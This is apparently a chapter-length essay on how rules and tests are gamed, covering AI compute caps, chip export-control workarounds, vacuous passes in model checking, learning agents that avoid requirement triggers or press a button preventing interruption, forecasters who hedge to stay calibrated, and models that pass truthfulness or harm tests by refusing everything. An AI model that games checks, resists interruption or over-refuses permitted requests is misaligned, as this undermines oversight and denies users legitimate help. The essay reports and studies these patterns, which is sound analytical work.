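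"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and a reply to that post notes that the largest models, such as Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶. If so, Anthropic is still above the threshold as a company, even though many of its models are below it. Kaplan thinks a company could in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶, though it would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments and generating data.

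Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP, rather than treating this as a way out of regulation. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that the proposed threshold is about a hundredth of what leading models use, and that the cost of complying would fall hardest on small companies (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). McCandlish's statement undercuts the first objection, since many leading models use less than ten times the proposed threshold. The second objection is stronger, because any fixed threshold will catch more small developers as training gets cheaper, though lawmakers could exempt them with a revenue test like the one California uses for some duties.

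Lowering the threshold also helps only temporarily. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a threshold ten times lower would be out of date again in about two years.

### A cap on the share of compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a much broader limit, on the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable, whether through pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments or generating data. Moving effort from one of these to another wouldn't lower the count. The limit would also slow the discovery of better algorithms, because experiments use computing power too.

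Each company would log every job it runs, record whether the job advances capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check them. In one illustration, a company reduces the share of its compute that goes to capabilities from 66% to 20% and uses most of the freed chips to serve customers.

A cap set as a percentage of compute allows more capabilities work as the company's compute grows. Suppose a company starts with 100 units of compute, doubles its total every year, and has to keep capabilities work to 15% of that total.

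| Years from the start | Total compute | Capabilities work with no cap (66%) | Capabilities work under the cap (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 66 | 15 |
| 1 | 200 | 132 | 30 |
| 2 | 400 | 264 | 60 |
| 3 | 800 | 528 | 120 |

Early in the third year, the company does more capabilities work under the cap than it did before the cap was introduced. It still does less than a quarter of what it would have done without the cap, so the rule delays the work, whereas a limit of 15 units would hold it at a fixed level.

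The company can also deliberately loosen the cap by adding to the total. To gain 10 more units for capabilities work, it must buy about 67 units and use the other 57 for something else. If customers pay for those 57, the extra research allowance costs the company little. This resembles offsetting, except that the company enlarges the total instead of cancelling part of the count.

In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and would use it to set up something more durable. When the cap ended, a company could immediately move its chips back to research, so this plan has an overhang too.

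Dean and Larsen don't think basic record-keeping would stop a company that wanted to cheat. They believe stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. Two of the loopholes that worry them most are renting computers outside the company and labelling capabilities research as something else. Staff could do either without meaning to deceive anyone, because much safety research also makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen would count such mixed work as capabilities research, but admit they have no precise definition.

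### Chips with slower connections

US export controls on AI chips had the same problem. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require a licence to sell China any chip that both had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

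Nvidia's A100 chip met both conditions, with a performance score of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600. Nvidia lowered the connection speed to 400, kept the performance score the same, and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the faster H100, whose Chinese version was the H800. Slow connections matter when thousands of chips train one model together, but engineers can partly make up for them with better software. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

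In October 2023 the department dropped the connection speed from the test, so that performance alone could trigger the licence requirement. That would have created an incentive to split the chip. A half-size A100 would score 2,496, well below 4,800, and a buyer could use twice as many. The department therefore added *performance density*, the performance score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A100 covers 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. Cutting the chip in half halves both its score and its area, so the density stays the same. Under the revised rule, a chip with a density of at least 5.92 needs a licence if it scores 1,600 or more, so each half would need one.

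To get below the density limit, a manufacturer has to spread the same performance over more silicon, which makes each unit of computing power more expensive. But the limit wouldn't apply to four quarter-size A100s, because each would score only 1,248, below the floor of 1,600.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, just under the limits of a second, lower tier of the rules. Its memory was faster than the H100's, and fast memory helps a chip run a trained model, especially one that reasons at length. The rules for chips did not count memory speed, and by then they no longer counted connection speed. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory speed or connection speed. The government later began to approve sales.

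## Can an agent pass a safety test that shows nothing?

An agent can pass some safety tests whether or not it is safe. This happens when the situation a test covers never arises, when the agent's errors cancel out in the score, or when the agent never says anything that could be wrong.

### Requests that never arrive

Chip designers use a program called a *model checker* to examine every possible run of a design and look for one that breaks a requirement. They write requirements in *temporal logic*, which adds terms such as G ("at every moment from now on") and F ("now or at some later moment") to ordinary logic. The requirement that a grant follows every request is

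G(request → F grant).

A design passes if it answers every request. It also passes if a faulty connection stops requests from ever arriving.

In the late 1990s, Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh at IBM developed an automatic test for such vacuous passes, and Kupferman and Vardi later generalised it. The model checker changes part of a requirement that has passed, and then checks the design again:

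1. Pick a part of the requirement, such as "grant".
2. Replace it with whatever makes the requirement hardest to meet. Grants can only help, so the replacement is "false".
3. Simplify the result. "F false" can never hold, so the new requirement is G(¬request), meaning that no request ever arrives.
4. Check the design against the new requirement. If it passes, the original pass was vacuous. If it fails, the model checker produces a run that contains a request. The design met the original requirement, so that run must also contain a grant, and an engineer can study it as an example of the requirement at work.

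Other replacements for "grant" don't need checking, because all of them would be easier to satisfy than "false". A requirement with ten parts therefore needs at most ten extra checks.

The model checker can also replace "request" with "true", which gives a requirement that grants keep coming whether or not anyone makes a request. A pedestrian crossing that turns green every minute would pass this version, so its original pass was vacuous too. Pressing the button makes no difference at such a crossing, though the designers may have wanted that.

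Replacing one part at a time can miss a vacuous pass when the same part appears twice. For example, the requirement that a door is always either open or not open is useless because no door can fail it. If the checker replaces only the first "open" with "false", the door must never be open, and a door that sometimes opens fails. If it replaces "not open" with "false" instead, the door must always be open, and a door that sometimes closes fails. Neither check reveals that the original requirement is useless. Later researchers handled these cases by replacing every occurrence at once.

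The IBM researchers reported that about 20% of requirements passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design. These passes, they said, always pointed to a real problem in the design, the requirement or the model of the surroundings. But Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers don't regard every vacuous pass as a problem, and that with some definitions of vacuity, users can wait a long time for results that don't interest them.

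Commercial model checkers now routinely test for vacuity, but developers of AI agents have no equivalent. *Bounded Loops* (2026) examines the software that runs such agents and determines when they have finished a task. This software mostly relies on handwritten checks, such as running a set of tests. A check that no test has failed would pass even if the test folder were empty.

### Agents that prevent the trigger

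A faulty wire stops requests by accident, but a program that searches for ways to meet a requirement may stop them because doing so meets the requirement. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example from *reactive synthesis*, in which software automatically designs a controller to meet a requirement. Two robots share a maze of six cells. Each has to keep visiting two corners, and both have to pass through the middle. The first robot's requirement is to keep visiting its corners if the other robot keeps visiting its own.

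A synthesis tool called slugs designed a robot that moves into one of a second robot's corners and stays there forever. The second robot can then never complete its rounds, so the first has no duty to complete its own. If the second robot doesn't set off immediately, the first parks in the middle passage instead, with the same effect. Majumdar and colleagues say synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies.

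They fix this by requiring that the other robot can still fulfil its side at every point. The robots then take turns in the passage. An ordinary requirement covers only what happens in a single run, but this one concerns what the other robot could still do, so Majumdar and colleagues changed the search algorithm. Its running time still grows with the square of the number of states.

A ban on all interference is too strict if a robot must sometimes block another to do its job. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes a weaker "best effort" condition, which lets a system block the other side only if every system that does the job would have to do so at that point.

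Learning agents can avoid triggers too. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, studied agents in FrozenLake, a standard gridworld where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. The requirement was

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

Under the last clause, an agent that steps on an activation square must later visit a reset square. Two eight-move routes reach the goal for the same reward. One visits both squares, while the other avoids the activation square.

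Bacchiani adapted the replacement method to measure which route an agent had learned. Replacing "reset" with "false" turns the last clause into a ban on the activation square. The *vacuity score* is the share of an agent's successful runs that would still pass under the changed rule, so it is 0 for an agent that always visits both squares and 1 for an agent that always avoids the activation square.

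Fifty agents learned under each of three reward schemes. Agents rewarded only at the end, for meeting the whole requirement, had vacuity scores 0.24 higher on average than other agents that performed equally well. Agents that also got credit for progress along the way scored 0.17 lower than agents that performed equally well. Agents rewarded only for the original task showed no clear difference.

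None of the rewards favoured avoiding the activation square. Bacchiani proves that adding credit for progress doesn't change which policies are best under the final reward, so the difference came from which of several equally good routes the agents happened to learn. If visiting the reset square had reduced the agent's reward, the best policy would have been to avoid the activation square.

In another test, a simulated taxi had to return to a maintenance point if it ever entered a warning area. Every trained agent stayed out of that area, including those whose reward had nothing to do with the requirement, so staying out doesn't prove that the requirement caused the behavior.

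Bacchiani proves that deleting the clause and retraining the agent can mislead as a test of whether the clause matters. If a policy is certain to meet the full requirement, it also earns the maximum reward under the weaker one. The original and retrained agents may therefore differ only because they settled on different best policies. Bacchiani also examined 173 published requirements and found that only 631 of their 4,526 parts passed a basic screen for whether deleting them would be a valid test.

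Requirements can still change behaviour. In a gridworld with a button that stops anyone from interrupting the agent, 47 of 50 agents pressed the button when rewarded only for the task. None did when the reward depended on a requirement that forbade pressing it. The agents trained with the requirement reached the goal half the time, the most possible without the button.

Agents can also gain by triggering an exception to a rule. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) calls this *norm avoidance*. In its example, a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man, the player must not eat ghosts but may eat an orange ghost beside it in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so a learning agent has a reason to approach orange ones. The thesis compares this with people who adopted dogs during the Covid-19 lockdowns so they could go outside.

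One remedy in the thesis is to hold the agent responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. The agent's first priority is then to avoid outright violations, its second is to avoid using exceptions it is responsible for, and its last is to pursue reward. This can be too harsh on someone who adopted a dog for company and now has to walk it. A more complex version excuses an agent that triggered the exception while pursuing another legitimate goal, but the designer has to list those goals.

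### Forecasters who hedge

A test can also show nothing when its subject faces plenty of cases and gets many of them wrong. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 70% of the days when she announced a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure she uses. Suppose she has announced the chance x on n(x) of the past t days, and it rained on r(x) of them. Her calibration score is

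K = Σₓ (n(x)/t) · (r(x)/n(x) − x)²,

and a score of zero is perfect.

Suppose it rains every other day. Foster and Hart (2023) compare a forecaster who announces 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one with another who always announces 50%. Both have a perfect calibration score of zero, although only the first tells people when to expect rain. The second is off by 50 percentage points every day, but the errors on wet and dry days have opposite signs and cancel. Cautious episodes cancelled unsafe ones in the same way in the learning agent's signed violation.

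A forecaster who always said 50% would fail a calibration test in a place where it rained on 80% of days. But Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass anywhere. For any tolerance ε above zero, some forecasting method has an expected calibration score that eventually falls to ε or below, whatever the sequence of wet and dry days.

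The forecaster has to choose some forecasts at random. Otherwise, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain exactly when her forecast was below 50%, and each figure she used would differ from the actual frequency of rain by at least 50 percentage points. The theorem allows the opponent to know her method and her record, but not the result of today's random draw.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, explain why randomising works. For each possible forecast x, the forecaster keeps track of the gap

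G(x) = r(x) − x · n(x),

the number of wet days beyond what the forecast implied. She wants to keep the sum of the squared gaps small. If today's forecast is c, and a is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, that sum changes by 2G(c)(a − c) + (a − c)². The last term is too small to matter in the long run, so she tries to keep G(c)(a − c) from being positive on average.

If some forecast has a gap of zero, she announces it. Otherwise, she looks for two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has a positive gap and the higher one a negative gap. Such a pair must exist, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% of the days when she forecasts 0%, or on more than 100% of the days when she forecasts 100%.

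Suppose she forecasts in steps of 10 percentage points. It has rained on 10 of the 20 days when she forecast 40%, which is two too many, and on 9 of the 20 days when she forecast 50%, which is one too few. She now announces 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, so that the two gaps balance: 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0.

| Today's weather | G(c)(a − c) if she says 40% | G(c)(a − c) if she says 50% | Average |
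|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.07 |
| Dry | 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8 | −1 × (−0.5) = 0.5 | 0.07 |

Rain makes her record worse at 40% and better at 50%, and a dry day does the reverse. She chooses between the two forecasts with odds that make the average change the same either way, so she doesn't need to know whether it will rain. The small error that remains shrinks as she uses finer steps. With a slightly refined version of the method, the average gap between forecast and frequency falls to 5 percentage points for steps of 10, and to half a point for steps of 1. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the forecaster is repairing her past record.

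The method needs a long series of forecasts, and the forecaster must learn each result before making the next forecast. A language model that states its confidence in 1,000 answers before anyone marks them couldn't use the method. But if the model were given its usual accuracy on such questions, say 60%, it could state 60% confidence in every answer and be well calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

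Calibration is still useful to people who act on forecasts. A traveller can use a calibrated forecast as stated, without studying the local forecaster's habits. Foster and Hart describe an online retailer whose old sales forecasts were badly calibrated, so its buyers had learned to order more than forecast. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced the old one, the retailer lost money until the buyers stopped correcting for the old model's error.

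### What proper scoring rules add

The usual way to detect uninformative forecasts is to score each one against its own outcome before averaging. The *Brier score* is the average of (a − c)², so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. If the true chance of rain is p, the expected score for announcing c is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

A lower score is better, and this one is lowest when c = p. A rule that makes the true probability the best forecast is called *proper*.

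The Brier score is the sum of the calibration score and a *refinement* score, which measures how much the weather varied among days with the same forecast. In the example where it rains every other day, the scores are as follows.

| Forecaster | Calibration | Refinement | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% before wet days, 0% before dry days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score for identifying expertise, because anyone can make the calibration score as small as they like.

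Suppose the traveller loses 1 by carrying an umbrella and 3 by getting wet. If the forecast is 50% every day, she should always carry the umbrella, for a loss of 1 a day. With the informed forecasts, she carries it only on wet days and loses 0.5 a day on average. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that people who act on calibrated forecasts have no regret in the long run, meaning that they could not have done better by consistently responding to a given forecast in some other way. The traveller who hears "50%" every day has no regret in this sense, but she loses twice as much as she would with the informed forecasts.

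A proper score loses its advantage if an examiner turns it into a pass mark. Suppose forecasters pass if their Brier score is 0.25 or less. Anyone who always announces 50% is certain to pass. A stricter mark can make exaggeration a better strategy than honesty. Suppose a forecaster must score 0.1 or less on a single day and believes the chance of rain is 60%. If she announces 60%, she scores 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it doesn't, so she fails either way. If she announces 70%, she scores 0.09 if it rains, which gives her a 60% chance of passing by her own estimate.

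No fixed passing score suits every setting either. An expert forecasting the toss of a fair coin can't expect to score better than 0.25, while an amateur in a desert can score close to zero by always forecasting a low chance of rain. It is fairer to compare forecasters on the same events and to include a simple method, such as always forecasting the historical average. This comparison also shows whether any of the forecasters knows something.

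### Answers that commit to nothing

A language model can pass a truthfulness test by declining to answer every question if the test penalizes only false claims. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. It counts an answer as truthful if it makes no false claim, so "I have no comment" is truthful. The best model tested gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. A program that always printed "I have no comment" would have scored 100%, so *TruthfulQA* also scores informativeness separately, and the program would have scored zero on that measure.

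Newer tests often count right answers, wrong answers and refusals to guess. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI gave results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A test that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini above the other model, even though o4-mini is wrong almost three times as often. Counting only wrong answers would rank a model that never answers above both.

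OpenAI's researchers proposed telling the model how confident it should be before answering. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and declining earns zero. A model with probability p of being right therefore gains on average from answering only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the figures above would give o4-mini −51 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. Declining every question would have scored higher than either, although neither model took the test under those rules.

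Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, used the same scoring in AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions published in November 2025. Scores run from −100 to 100. A model that knows nothing can guarantee a zero by declining every question, so only a positive score shows that its answers are worth having. The best model in the original paper, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Later models have done better.

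Tests for harmful answers have the same weakness, since a model can pass them by refusing every request. *OR-Bench* (2025), by Cui and colleagues, measured how often more than 20 models refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The models that refused the most harmful requests also tended to refuse the most harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. When a test includes only harmful requests, some of the apparent safety is therefore a general tendency to refuse.

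Developers now often report both kinds of error. In 2025 Anthropic tested filters designed to block *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier version had resisted attacks but refused too many harmless questions to be practical. In January 2026 the company reported that a newer version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

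Even a figure that low can hide a problem, because most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with a forbidden subject. Suppose 1% of users ask about biology or chemistry and receive all the needless refusals. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% would then mean that the filters turned away one in 20 of those users.

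## Which rule designs survive offsetting?

Agents split, cancel and average because a rule's formula gives them an incentive to. Designers can remove some of these incentives by choosing a better formula, but removing the rest requires information about the agent that a regulator may not have.

### When does splitting pay?

Let f(x) be the burden that a rule places on an activity of size x, such as a fee or the profit a company gives up by complying. Splitting never pays if

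f(x + y) ≤ f(x) + f(y)

for all sizes x and y, because the two parts then bear at least as much as the whole. Mathematicians call such a function *subadditive*. If the inequality is reversed, merging never pays.

A burden that removes both incentives must satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Then f(2x) = 2f(x), f(3x) = 3f(x) and so on, so f(m/n) = (m/n) · f(1) for every fraction m/n. If the burden also never falls as the activity grows, its values between the fractions are fixed too, so f(x) = kx for some constant k, which means the burden must be proportional to size.

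The table shows how four burdens apply to the plant that releases 50 units of poison, first as one company and then as five subsidiaries that release 10 each.

| Burden on x units | One company | Five subsidiaries |
|---|---|---|
| x | 50 | 50 |
| 20 + x | 70 | 150 |
| x²/50 | 50 | 10 |
| Nothing on the first 10 units, then 1 per unit | 40 | 0 |

The fixed charge in the second row discourages splitting, but five small companies could save 80 by merging. The rules in the other two unequal rows reward splitting.

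Every rule with an exempt zone has the fault in the last row. Suppose the burden f is zero up to size T. An agent can split an activity of any size z into n equal parts, each no larger than T. If f is subadditive, so that splitting never lowers the total burden, then f(z) ≤ n · f(z/n) = 0. A rule that exempts small activities and fully resists splitting must therefore exempt everything. This applies to the $10,000 threshold for cash reports and to thresholds for training compute.

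The proof assumes that splitting is free. The plant earns $8,000 a unit, so an extra subsidiary with its own allowance of 10 units is worth setting up only if it costs less than $80,000. A regulator could charge every site $80,000, but a workshop that earns $8,000 from its single unit would have to close. If a subsidiary costs $20,000 to run, the regulator could instead remove the gain from splitting by reducing the allowance to 2.5 units, but this would also leave an honest plant with a quarter of its former allowance.

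A charge proportional to the release may not match the harm. Fifty units in one town may do more than five times the damage of 10 units, which would justify a charge that rises faster than the release. The regulator can keep that charge if it adds up releases by town instead of by company. Five subsidiaries on one site then pay as much in total as one company would, while a company that spreads its plants among five towns rightly pays less.

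### Why two accounts can look safer than one

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) makes the best-known case for subadditivity in finance, listing it as one of four properties that a sound risk measure should have. Exchanges require traders to deposit money against possible losses. If the deposit for two positions together is larger than the sum of the deposits for each, a trader can save money by holding them in separate accounts. A company under a similar capital requirement has a reason to split into two affiliates.

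Value at risk can give a bank an incentive to split its loans between accounts. Suppose each of two independent loans has a 0.8% chance of losing $100 million and otherwise loses nothing. Each has a 99% value at risk of zero. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.992², or about 1.6%, so a bank that holds both in one account has a value at risk of $100 million. If the bank holds them in separate accounts, the total is zero. Expected shortfall at the 97.5% level is $32 million for each loan and $64 million for the pair, so the bank gains nothing by separating them.

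*The VaR at Risk* (Galichon, 2021) proves that a company free to create subsidiaries can reduce its total requirement under value at risk to zero. The company divides its possible losses into bands, each with less than a 1% chance of occurring, and assigns one band to each subsidiary. Each subsidiary pays the whole loss if the loss falls within its band and nothing otherwise, so its 99% value at risk is zero. If one particular loss is too likely to fit into a band, the company can pick one of 101 subsidiaries at random to bear whatever loss occurs, so that each has less than a 1% chance of paying.

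As Galichon says, the construction is too stylised to describe what banks did before the 2008 crisis. It suggests that regulators might charge companies for complexity, with a fee that rises with the number of subsidiaries, but it doesn't show how high the fee should be.

Wang (2016) defines the gain from splitting a risk as the requirement on the whole risk minus the lowest total requirement that any division can achieve. That gain is zero for every possible risk exactly when the risk measure is subadditive. So regulators who choose a subadditive measure don't need to anticipate particular schemes for dividing a risk, though they still need an honest account of the risk.

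### Sharing out a fixed total

Sometimes a regulator has to divide a fixed amount, such as a region's permitted emissions, among those who want a share. Economists have studied this problem in the case of bankrupt companies. *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) describes a company that is worth 6 and owes its three creditors 1, 3 and 3.

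One well-known rule divides the money as equally as possible without paying anyone more than they are owed. It awards 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor transfers one unit of their claim to the first, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and everyone gets 2. The first two creditors receive 4 between them instead of 3.5, and can share the gain. The second creditor could instead split their original claim of 3 into two claims of 1.5 under different names, and the rule would pay both in full.

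Under proportional division, each creditor gets 6/7 of what they are owed, so moving claims between creditors doesn't change their combined payout. Ju and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that resists both merging and splitting, provided the rule must pay out the whole amount, make no negative awards and work for at least three potential claimants. Equal shares also resist transfers within a fixed group, but they fail if someone can invent another claimant.

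The same mathematics applies to redistributing income. If a scheme must never let people gain as a group by moving income among themselves, or let anyone gain by giving income away, it must have a flat tax rate and fixed payments to each person. A progressive tax therefore gives some people a reason to shift income to a relative in a lower tax band.

Designers have more choice if they need to block only one of the two manoeuvres. In *Claims manipulations discriminate between egalitarian rules*, Yin, Calleja and Izquierdo Aznar single out the nearly equal rule in the bankruptcy example by requiring a strong form of resistance to merging. That rule would suit a regulator who could verify identities but not detect secret partnerships.

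The designers of Bitcoin had neither kind of information. Computers called miners compete to add each block of transactions, and anyone can run miners under many names. A miner's expected reward is proportional to its computing power. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) compares this proportional rule with two alternatives. Suppose someone and their only rival each have four units of computing power.

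| Reward proportional to | Share with one account | Share with four accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 50% | 50% |
| Its square root | 50% | 67% |
| Its square | 50% | 20% |

Miners gain by splitting up under the square-root rule and by pooling under the square rule. For example, under the square rule, four separate miners with one unit each could raise their combined share from 20% to 50% by pooling.

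The proportional rule resists pooling if miners care only about their average reward, but not if they dislike risk. In Bitcoin, one miner wins the whole reward for each block. A small miner might wait 20 years for a first win, so many join pools that pay smaller amounts more often. Chen and colleagues prove that if miners dislike risk, no rule that awards the prize by lottery and treats miners alike can resist both splitting and pooling, unless it pays nothing. Dividing each reward among all miners in proportion to their computing power would solve the problem, because a pool would then have no risk left to reduce.

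Auctions are harder to protect. *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms* (Yokoo, 2010) describes a bidder who values item A at $6, item B at $5 and the pair at $11. A rival values the pair at $8 and either item alone at nothing. The standard auction for such cases charges winners whatever their presence costs the other bidders, so the first bidder gets both items for $8.

The bidder could instead bid $6 for A under one name and $5 for B under another. Without the first name's bid, the rival would have won the pair, which it values at $8. With that bid, the other participants get $5 of value, so the first name pays the difference of $3. By the same reasoning, the second name pays $2. The bidder pays $5 in total, $3 less than it would under a single name.

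No auction of this kind can resist false names and also always give the items to the people who value them most. Designers can check identities, which is difficult online, or accept that some items will go to bidders who value them less.

### A harmful detour that costs nothing

A formula also determines whether cancelling pays. Suppose a designer scores each state s of the world with a damage function F(s) and charges an agent for the change at every step. Over T steps the charges are

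[F(s₁) − F(s₀)] + [F(s₂) − F(s₁)] + … + [F(s_T) − F(s_T₋₁)] = F(s_T) − F(s₀).

The rule penalizes the agent at every step, but the intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on where the agent starts and ends. The agent can therefore do any amount of damage along the way and erase the penalty by putting things back.

Suppose a plant puts 50 units of poison into a clean lake on Monday. It either leaves them there all week, removes them on Friday, or removes them on Tuesday. The lake is measured each evening, and the table gives the total penalty by Friday evening.

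| What the penalty counts | Never removed | Removed on Friday | Removed on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final level, or the sum of signed changes | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Increases only | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| All changes, up or down | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| The level every evening | 250 | 200 | 50 |

If the harm comes from long exposure, the rule in the last row is best, because it gives the plant a reason to clean up quickly. If the fish die within an hour, removing the poison later doesn't help them, so the rule in the second row matches the harm. The rule in the third row penalises the plant for cleaning up, much as stepwise inaction penalised the shopping robot for closing the door. The rule in the first row is suitable only when a later repair completely reverses the damage.

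A designer who wants to penalize detours must use a penalty that doesn't reduce to a difference between two states. Some round trips, including useful ones, will then leave the agent with a net penalty. To exempt the useful ones, the designer has to specify which ones those are.

### Counting overshoots and adding up owners

Strong violation counts only overshoots, so a cautious day cannot make up for a dangerous one. The regulator therefore needs a separate record for each day, or for each patient in the drug example, instead of a total.

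This method also counts measurement errors as violations. Suppose the plant releases exactly 10 units a day under a limit of 10, and its meter reads either 9 or 11 with equal probability. Over 100 days the signed errors roughly cancel, but the recorded overshoots add up to about 50 units. To avoid recording any violations, the plant would have to aim for 9 units and give up a tenth of its production. That is worthwhile for a poison that kills in a single dose, but wasteful for one that harms people only through years of exposure.

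Under aggregation by common control, a regulator adds up the releases of all companies with the same owner. This lets the regulator keep an exemption for small firms while preventing a large firm from using it through subsidiaries. The regulator has to know who controls each company, and the definition of control is itself a threshold. If control means owning more than half the shares, a firm can keep 49% of each subsidiary and control it by contract.

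Aggregation by owner can also be too strict, because one company's plants on two unconnected rivers would share a single allowance even though no fish is exposed to both. It can be too lenient as well, because five independent companies on the same river would each have their own allowance. Aggregation by river handles both cases, but the regulator then has to divide the river's allowance among the companies, which brings back the problem of the creditors.

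### A gross limit beside a net one

A regulator can limit both the gross amount and the net amount. The lakeside plant releases 50 units a day and purifies 45. Under a net limit of 10 alone, it could expand to 500 units and purify 490. If the purifier then broke down for a day, all 500 would reach the fish. Adding a gross limit of 60 would let the plant keep its purifier while ensuring that no more than 60 units reached the fish during a day-long breakdown.

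International banking rules use a similar pair of limits. Banks must hold Tier 1 capital, the kind that absorbs losses first, equal to about 8.5% of their assets weighted by risk, including a standard buffer. Under a separate *leverage ratio*, this capital must also be at least 3% of their total exposure, mostly without weights. Suppose a bank holds $1,000 billion of assets with an average risk weight of 2%. The weighted rule requires only $1.7 billion of capital, which a 0.17% fall in the value of the assets would wipe out. The leverage ratio requires $30 billion, so the bank can survive a larger mistake in the weights.

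The gross limit gives the bank a reason to replace safe assets with riskier ones. If the average weight is 20%, the weighted rule requires $17 billion of capital and the leverage ratio still requires $30 billion, so the bank can raise the average weight to 35% without needing more capital. It also has a reason to drop safe business that earns little. *Regulatory arbitrage*, a comment on the trade site Risk.net, notes that banks' efforts to escape the leverage ratio focused on a few business lines, above all repo trading, which has low margins and is mostly backed by government bonds.

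A tight gross limit prevents good offsets along with bad ones, so a gross limit works best as a backstop, set loosely enough that the net limit usually binds first. Regulators need to measure both amounts, but they don't need to know whether each offset is sound.

### Clauses against hedging and avoidance

An anti-hedging clause, such as the one for bankers' deferred bonuses, is more selective. It forbids people to cancel the particular exposure that a rule is meant to make them keep, but it is hard to enforce and can make them too cautious.

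Tax authorities can't list every scheme in advance, so many countries also have a *general anti-avoidance rule*, which lets the authorities cancel the tax benefits of an arrangement that follows the wording of the law but defeats its purpose. The United States has a similar doctrine, which Congress wrote into statute in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. If either condition fails, the taxpayer loses the tax benefit and owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if they didn't disclose the relevant facts.

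The first condition is close to a test for vacuous compliance. If the plant moves its chimneys into five subsidiaries and does nothing else, only the count changes, whereas buying a purifier reduces the poison that reaches the lake. An investigator can tell the difference without asking what anyone intended, so the test also works for a learning program.

In principle, such a rule can reach all five routes, including ones that nobody foresaw. But someone has to decide what would have happened without the arrangement and what the original rule was for. Companies may not know whether an unusual plan is legal until a court rules years later, and some will give up honest plans to be safe. Britain tries to limit this problem by applying its rule only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as reasonable, and an independent panel gives opinions on individual cases. The narrow test protects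 honest taxpayers but lets borderline schemes through.

The method also works better for occasional decisions than for thousands of automated ones. A designer could use another program to evaluate each of an AI agent's actions, but an agent trained to pass those evaluations may learn what they miss.

### Several measures, or the harm itself

Rule designers can make substitution harder by using several measures at once. For example, a plant might have to meet a limit on the listed chemical, a limit on the total of all chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and a test of whether fish survive in its wastewater. To avoid the rule by substitution, the plant would need a chemical that gets past all three.

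The plant must pass each test separately. If the regulator averages the scores, a good result on one test can cancel a bad result on another, which allows netting again. But separate tests produce more false alarms. If each of ten independent tests wrongly rejects 5% of harmless plans, together they reject 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Extra tests also add little if they all miss the same thing, such as a chemical that harms people but not fish.

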